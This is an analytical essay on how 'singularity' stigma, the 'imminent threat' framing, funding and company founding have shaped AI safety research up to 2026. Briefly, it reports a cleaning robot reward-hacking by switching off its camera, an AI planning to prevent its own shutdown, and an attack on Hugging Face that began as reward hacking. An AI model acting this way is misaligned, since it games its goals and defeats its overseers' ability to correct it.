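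In the same magazine, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that the poll had asked only about dates and that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being near. They cited Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which had asked about consequences. More than half of its respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

Their reply carried extra weight because Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an outsider.

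### "Robust", "beneficial" and "accidents"

While this argument continued, other researchers avoided it by describing the problem differently. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter didn't mention a singularity. The accompanying research agenda quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but also its request for more research. It covered long-term questions of control alongside ordinary ones about security, law and jobs.

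Thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed the letter. Musk donated $10 million, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, which it chose from nearly 300 applicants.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in 2016, went further in the same direction. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, then at Google and now head of Anthropic. He and his five co-authors wrote about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of an AI system did not intend. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They illustrated five problems with a cleaning robot:

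- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check every decision, so the robot has to learn from occasional feedback that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
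- **Distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes this list as a technical version of the philosophical concerns that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised. Scientists accepted part of the theory but not its name, as they had with Gall's ideas about the brain.

The new vocabulary let researchers study the problems with ordinary experiments. A student could build a simulated robot, watch it cheat and test a remedy. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that workshops on AI safety had become a regular part of the main AI conferences, though the field still had no independent conference. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, found research on a wide range of risks and on that basis disputes the common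 view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk.

The five problems also turned out to be well chosen. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began as reward hacking. Researchers had identified this problem ten years earlier without mentioning a singularity, although they hadn't solved it.

### What the change of vocabulary left out

Amodei and his co-authors' approach works best for problems that current systems already have. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, though they were familiar with "Concrete Problems", the research priorities of 2015 and two agendas from MIRI researchers, one of which had "superintelligence" in its title.

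The association with science fiction is only one of four reasons Critch and Krueger suggest for the gap. Existential safety affects so many people that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher. Computer scientists also had no tradition of writing about the possible harms of their work. And most research that might prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers naturally explain it in terms of those.

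They regard the last of these as an advantage, because it lets people with different concerns work together. But it is a drawback if a solution to the small problem fails on the large one. Critch and Krueger give the example of switching off a misbehaving system. This works for a simple machine but may not work for an AI system that runs a country's food distribution, or one that plans ahead to prevent people from shutting it down. A researcher who tests an off switch only on weak systems could therefore give people false confidence about strong ones.

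Researchers also paid little attention to the intelligence explosion. Some members of the 2009 panel had asked for technical work on it, and philosophers such as Chalmers and economists such as Nordhaus did some in the following years. But Forethought's estimate of the returns to AI research, Ord's work on generation time, and Cunningham and his co-authors' calculation of the strength of the feedback loop all date from 2025 or 2026. Stigma could explain part of this delay, but a simpler explanation is that nobody could measure how much AI sped up AI research until AI was doing some of that research.

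People who work on AI safety now draw a boundary around their own field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In practice, it says, some of this research is treated as marginal or as outside AI safety, which affects the field's priorities and whose concerns institutions hear.

### What the critics were protecting

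Some critics had better reasons for the label than a resemblance to films. In Eden's 2013 volume, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles. Both beliefs concern events that would be momentous, are remote in time, and have never been observed. They found that neither logical argument nor observation adequately supported belief in an intelligence explosion. They concluded that believers were relying on faith, but didn't claim that an intelligence explosion would never happen.

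In the same volume, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living forever as software was science or faith. Her criticism applies mainly to Kurzweil's version of the singularity, because the fear that AI will kill everyone offers little religious comfort.

Bringsjord's complaint about evidence applies to both versions. It was fair in 2013, when believers could point to faster chips but not to AI that did AI research. It is less convincing now because METR's findings at Anthropic give people evidence to argue about.

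Exaggerated promises had also hurt AI researchers in the past. Popular Science blames unsupported optimism, like that of Simon and Minsky, for depriving AI research of funding for decades. A researcher who had lived through this could sincerely believe that talk of superhuman machines would damage useful work. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) reports a related view that people should avoid discussing AI risks in public because doing so might endanger funding, invite regulation or bring on another collapse.

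The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave a less self-interested reason. *AGI skepticism* summarises him as arguing that ethical concern is scarce and shouldn't be wasted on unlikely futures. The strength of this argument against research on AI risk depends on how unlikely the future in question is and how much concern the research uses up. In 2015, $7 million was a very small sum by the AI industry's standards.

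The critics probably improved the research as well. Amodei and his co-authors cited critics of speculative scenarios when they explained why they chose practical problems. Without that criticism, researchers might have spent longer debating the motives of imaginary superintelligences and less time studying how real systems cheat.

### Doubt as a political tool

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, had the opposite worry. In "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018), he argued that companies could encourage doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits and avoid regulation, much as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had encouraged doubt about cancer and global warming. He thought the tactic would probably succeed because the subject is inherently uncertain and companies could quote plenty of sincere sceptics.

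Baum thought most doubt about superintelligence was honest debate and didn't accuse those sceptics of dishonesty, though he thought some doubt might already be political. He used the history of other industries and the incentives of this one to show that companies could profit from spreading doubt, but he didn't claim to have found them doing so.

Critch and Krueger share part of this concern. They note that beliefs about climate change now follow party loyalties, and that discussion of AI risk would suffer if the same happened to it.

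Later events have only partly fit Baum's prediction. In 2026 the head of Nvidia dismissed the singularity, as Baum might have expected, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that it was near or had begun. Academics such as Floridi, who don't share Nvidia's financial interest in selling chips, have also dismissed it.

### Whether the stigma slowed research

The evidence that the label deterred researchers is almost entirely testimony. Critch and Krueger call sensational media coverage "a deterrent for some academics", but don't estimate how many. *AI Risk Skepticism* suggests that many researchers have "Terminator-aversion", which leads them to associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. It gives no measurements to support this conjecture about what other people think. MIRI reported what researchers had told it, but didn't publish how many it had asked. All of these sources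 wanted more research on AI risk, so they had reason to notice anything that discouraged it.

Critch and Krueger cite studies which argue that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and that similar pressures affect which problems scientists choose to study. If so, AI researchers are probably affected too, though the effect could be much larger or smaller.

The available figures don't show how many people avoided research on AI risk in earlier years, but they do suggest that by 2016 a large part of the field accepted the general subject. Nearly 300 applicants sought the 2015 grants, so many researchers were willing to work on safety once someone offered to fund it under a respectable name. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Critch and Krueger quote, 48% wanted society to give research on minimising AI's risks a higher priority, and only 12% wanted a lower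 one.

Counting papers before and after the change of vocabulary wouldn't settle the question either. Within about three years, neural networks began to work well, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, Musk gave his $10 million, and researchers started to write about robustness and accidents. Any of these could have produced more papers. Selman, who was working in the field at the time, attributes the change mostly to better machine perception.

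An experiment could measure the stigma that remains. A funding agency could send reviewers two versions of the same research proposal, one described as preventing accidents in advanced AI systems and the other as surviving a singularity, and compare the scores. The comparison would show how much the word "singularity" lowers an applicant's scores today, but not which questions researchers avoided in 2005 for fear that colleagues would laugh at them.

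## How the "imminent threat" framing affects research priorities

Ridicule may once have kept researchers away from AI risk, but by 2023 critics were complaining that people who call superintelligence an imminent threat had too much influence over what AI researchers study. They said the warnings took attention and money from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. They also said the warnings had built a rich research field around a speculative danger and were speeding up the race to build superintelligence. Each of these three charges needs its own evidence. For example, a rise in the number of AI safety papers would show that the field had grown, but not that anyone had neglected bias.

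### How a forecast can make itself true

Sociologists of expectations study how claims about the future affect the present, whether or not they turn out to be right. Mads Borup and three colleagues reviewed this research in 2006. In a typical case, researchers promise a new technology to win support. Once funders pay, the researchers have to deliver, so the promise becomes a work plan. Rivals join in for fear of being left behind, which makes the original promise look more credible.

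Moore's law is a common example of a forecast that held partly because companies worked to make it hold. In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed a trend in the number of components on a chip. The chip industry later wrote roadmaps that set out what suppliers had to achieve, and by when, to continue the trend.

People who believe a warning may prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that could misread the new year's date, and few serious failures followed. Warnings about superintelligence might persuade people to make AI safe, but they might also increase the danger by persuading each company to build it before a less careful rival does.

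*WHO and artificial intelligence* finds that academic and public debate mostly repeats "strong" narratives about AI, which include the singularity. "Weak" narratives, which are about specific applications, get less attention.

### The charge of distraction

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics, lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), she argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, drives the AI research agenda and creates a race to spread harmful systems.

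Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended this argument to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. The S stands for singularitarianism, the EA for effective altruism and the L for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they trace the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also say companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, since engineers can write safety procedures for those systems.

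Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* suggested that the warnings do damage in two ways. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the journal that when industry leaders write open letters, they are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". This is Gieryn's boundary work again, but this time the people who warn of superintelligence are accused of shutting others out.

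Some of these critics also use the "science fiction" label. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at Oxford, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems.

Some people who warn of extinction rank it above everything else. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton has said he considers being replaced by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These statements show two prominent people's priorities, but not whether any funding shifted as a result.

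The argument about eugenics is weaker, because the origins of an idea don't show whether it is true. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* also objects that much of what Torres criticises is ordinary moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to spend something on reducing the risk of extinction, but how much depends on the probability, whether the research would help, and what else the money could do.

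In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) replied that people can discuss extinction and present harms at the same time. Researchers have partly tested whether people do.

### An experiment on public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

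All participants then rated various risks. If the warnings distract people, those who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings differed from the control group's.

| What people rated about present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, possibly chance |
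| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

Only one of the six results supports the charge, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger sample. The one clear result contradicts the charge. People who read headlines about extinction did rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

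The warnings may also hold the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

This is good evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction make ordinary readers care less about bias. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, since participants read five headlines in one sitting. It is much weaker evidence about money and careers. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but a foundation with a fixed budget, a student choosing a thesis topic and a parliament with time for one AI bill all have to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)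 also notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and allocate funding and expertise.

### What papers and grants show

Publication counts give more direct evidence of how institutions behave. Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences also grew.

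The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, which is evidence against the claim that safety has drawn researchers away from ethics. The claim looks stronger at the seven conferences that don't specialise in ethics, where ethics' share of papers fell to 4.2% in 2025 while safety's reached 6.4%. Publication counts alone also can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable.

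Almost three-quarters of the safety papers concerned how to interpret a model's inner workings, how to attack it to find its weaknesses, or how to train it to behave as intended, rather than extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, tests of dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. The figures therefore don't show that research on extinction dominates AI conferences. They may undercount it, however, because safety researchers also publish on company websites and online forums.

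Silva, a strong critic of the safety field, uses the same data to make a different criticism, that safety researchers define harm too narrowly. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva counted most research on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for people who speak African American English. These are failures of a safety measure, but the papers describe them as ethics problems, so a safety researcher who read only safety papers could easily miss them.

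*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that 83% of co-author links are between researchers in the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of papers provide more than 85% of the links between the two fields. This separation is a reason to doubt that safety has grown mainly by recruiting people from ethics, but the evidence is weak because co-authorship records don't show what new safety researchers would otherwise have done.

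Grant data from a related field suggest that speculative topics don't automatically win funding. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on reducing bias with research on whether robots could have rights. The two subjects produced similar numbers of publications, but the bias research had about three times as many grants per publication (0.51 compared with 0.16). Governments and other institutions cited the bias research in 902 policy documents and the robot rights research in 136. But few people think robot rights are urgent, so this comparison can't show what happens when people describe a speculative risk as imminent. It also counts grants without considering their size.

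A survey of people who have changed careers would be a better test of the distraction charge. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. The charge would have support if many of its grantees had been about to study algorithmic bias, but if most would have joined software companies, then research on present harms lost few people to these fields.

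### How warnings built a research field

The evidence that the warnings built a field is much stronger. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together, according to the paper: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. An undergraduate might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, take career advice from the same movement, join an AI company, and read safety papers on the community's forums.

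In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped many of these groups with money from his FTX Future Fund. His company went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and her co-authors found that the community remained strong.

Other funders have since grown. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures as of 1 November. Many are best guesses, and the staff column counts people at the funders, not researchers.

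| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not stated | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
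| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million | 11 |

These total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with 140 staff. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, funding has grown substantially since 2015, when the Future of Life Institute's early grants came to about $7 million. Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, expects to give about $45 million in its first round.

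The framing clearly affects which projects get this money. In September Coefficient invited people to found new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would exclude a study of bias in hiring software unless it also addressed those risks.

But that researcher hasn't necessarily lost anything. Coefficient, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, grew partly out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and treats AI safety as one of about a dozen causes. If it had never worried about superintelligence, it might have spent the money on preventing malaria rather than on studying algorithmic bias. Some of the other money goes to present harms, since the OpenAI Foundation's plans include AI's effects on young people. The whole sum is also small compared with the industry's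 own spending, since the five largest American technology firms spent about $670 on capital projects in 2025 for every dollar these funders gave.

The concentration of the money is more worrying. Coefficient supplied over 70% of the 2025 total, so a mistaken idea at one organisation could mislead a large part of the field. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produce many of the surveys and measurements that people use to judge whether superintelligence is near. Sociologists of expectations look for this kind of loop, in which people who believe a forecast pay for the research that tests it. These groups do publish inconvenient results, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI, but a funder can still influence research by deciding which questions get studied.

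The field has also produced evidence that its critics can use. Coefficient has given more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and a Redwood staff member helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The resulting account is the best available source both for people who blame poor security and for people who fear loss of control.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. Universities are slow, but they expose researchers to colleagues who don't share their assumptions. But critics may exaggerate the safety community's influence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking, yet by Silva's count, safety is still a small share of papers at the main conferences.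 The claim is therefore more plausible for policy than for research.

### Companies founded on fear

People who fear superintelligence will still hurry to build it if they believe that it is coming, that nobody can stop it, and that it will be safer in their hands than in a rival's. Each new company founded for this reason gives the others one more competitor to worry about.

DeepMind's founding fits part of this pattern. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, under Marcus Hutter, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit. But the founders also wanted to understand intelligence and use it to solve other problems, so fear was at most one of their motives.

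OpenAI is a clearer case. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email, made public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, is unusually good evidence because Altman was explaining his reasoning privately, before he had OpenAI to promote.

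Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. They argued that safety researchers need to work on the most powerful models, and therefore need a company that can afford to build them. By its own account, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

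Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. His claim fits the record of how the companies began, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

So fear did help to create leading competitors. It is harder to say how much it sped up AI as a whole. Transformer points out that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, since training a language model then took only a handful of chips, but OpenAI made it in 2018. Someone else would probably have made it later, because Google had published the underlying design the year before and had strong commercial reasons to develop it. At most, this history suggests that fear started the race earlier and brought in more competitors.

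*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related claim that talk of extinction causes hype and investment. It proposes instead that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that the investment then made more people worry about extinction. This is convincing for the boom after 2022, since investors could see a popular product, but less so for the years before, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell and depended on people who took AGI seriously.

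### From the extinction statement to the pauses of 2026

In March 2023, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter calling for laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. No major laboratory stopped, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. In May, Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for no specific action, which made it easy for the heads of competing companies to sign.

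Governments responded quickly. In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then America's vice-president, answered the emphasis on extinction by asking whether it was not "existential" for an old man when a faulty algorithm cut him off from his health care.

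A House of Lords committee soon took a similar view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't be ruled out.

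In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Critics who call the "imminent threat" framing a distraction had predicted that governments would neglect bias. In Britain's case they were right about the outcome but less right about the reason, because ministers cited national security and crime instead of superintelligence. The British institute also still supports research on long-term control. It runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Manifund.

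The same narrowing has happened inside companies. Their voluntary safety frameworks list capabilities that would trigger extra precautions. Silva finds that most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but not racial discrimination. One of the two exceptions is Nvidia, whose chief executive calls the singularity made up. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) likewise finds that OpenAI's texts for general audiences mostly replace "ethics" with "safety". A company can still address bias under another name, and discrimination laws apply regardless. But without a trigger for discrimination, the framework wouldn't require the company to delay a release over evidence of severe discrimination.

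In 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. That September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow its progress in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Critics who share Nature's concerns could object that executives were again proposing the terms of their own regulation.

The pause is some evidence against the idea that fear only makes companies hurry, since OpenAI gave up training time that its rivals could use. But the pause was short and followed an actual attack, which may have persuaded the company when years of warnings hadn't. Anthropic's record is harder to reconcile with its warnings. By METR's estimate, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before while Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. He could answer that a company that slows down alone just gives others the lead. That may be true, but the same reasoning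 started the race. If several leading companies made real sacrifices to slow down, and let outsiders check that they had, that would be much better evidence that the warnings can restrain the people who give them.
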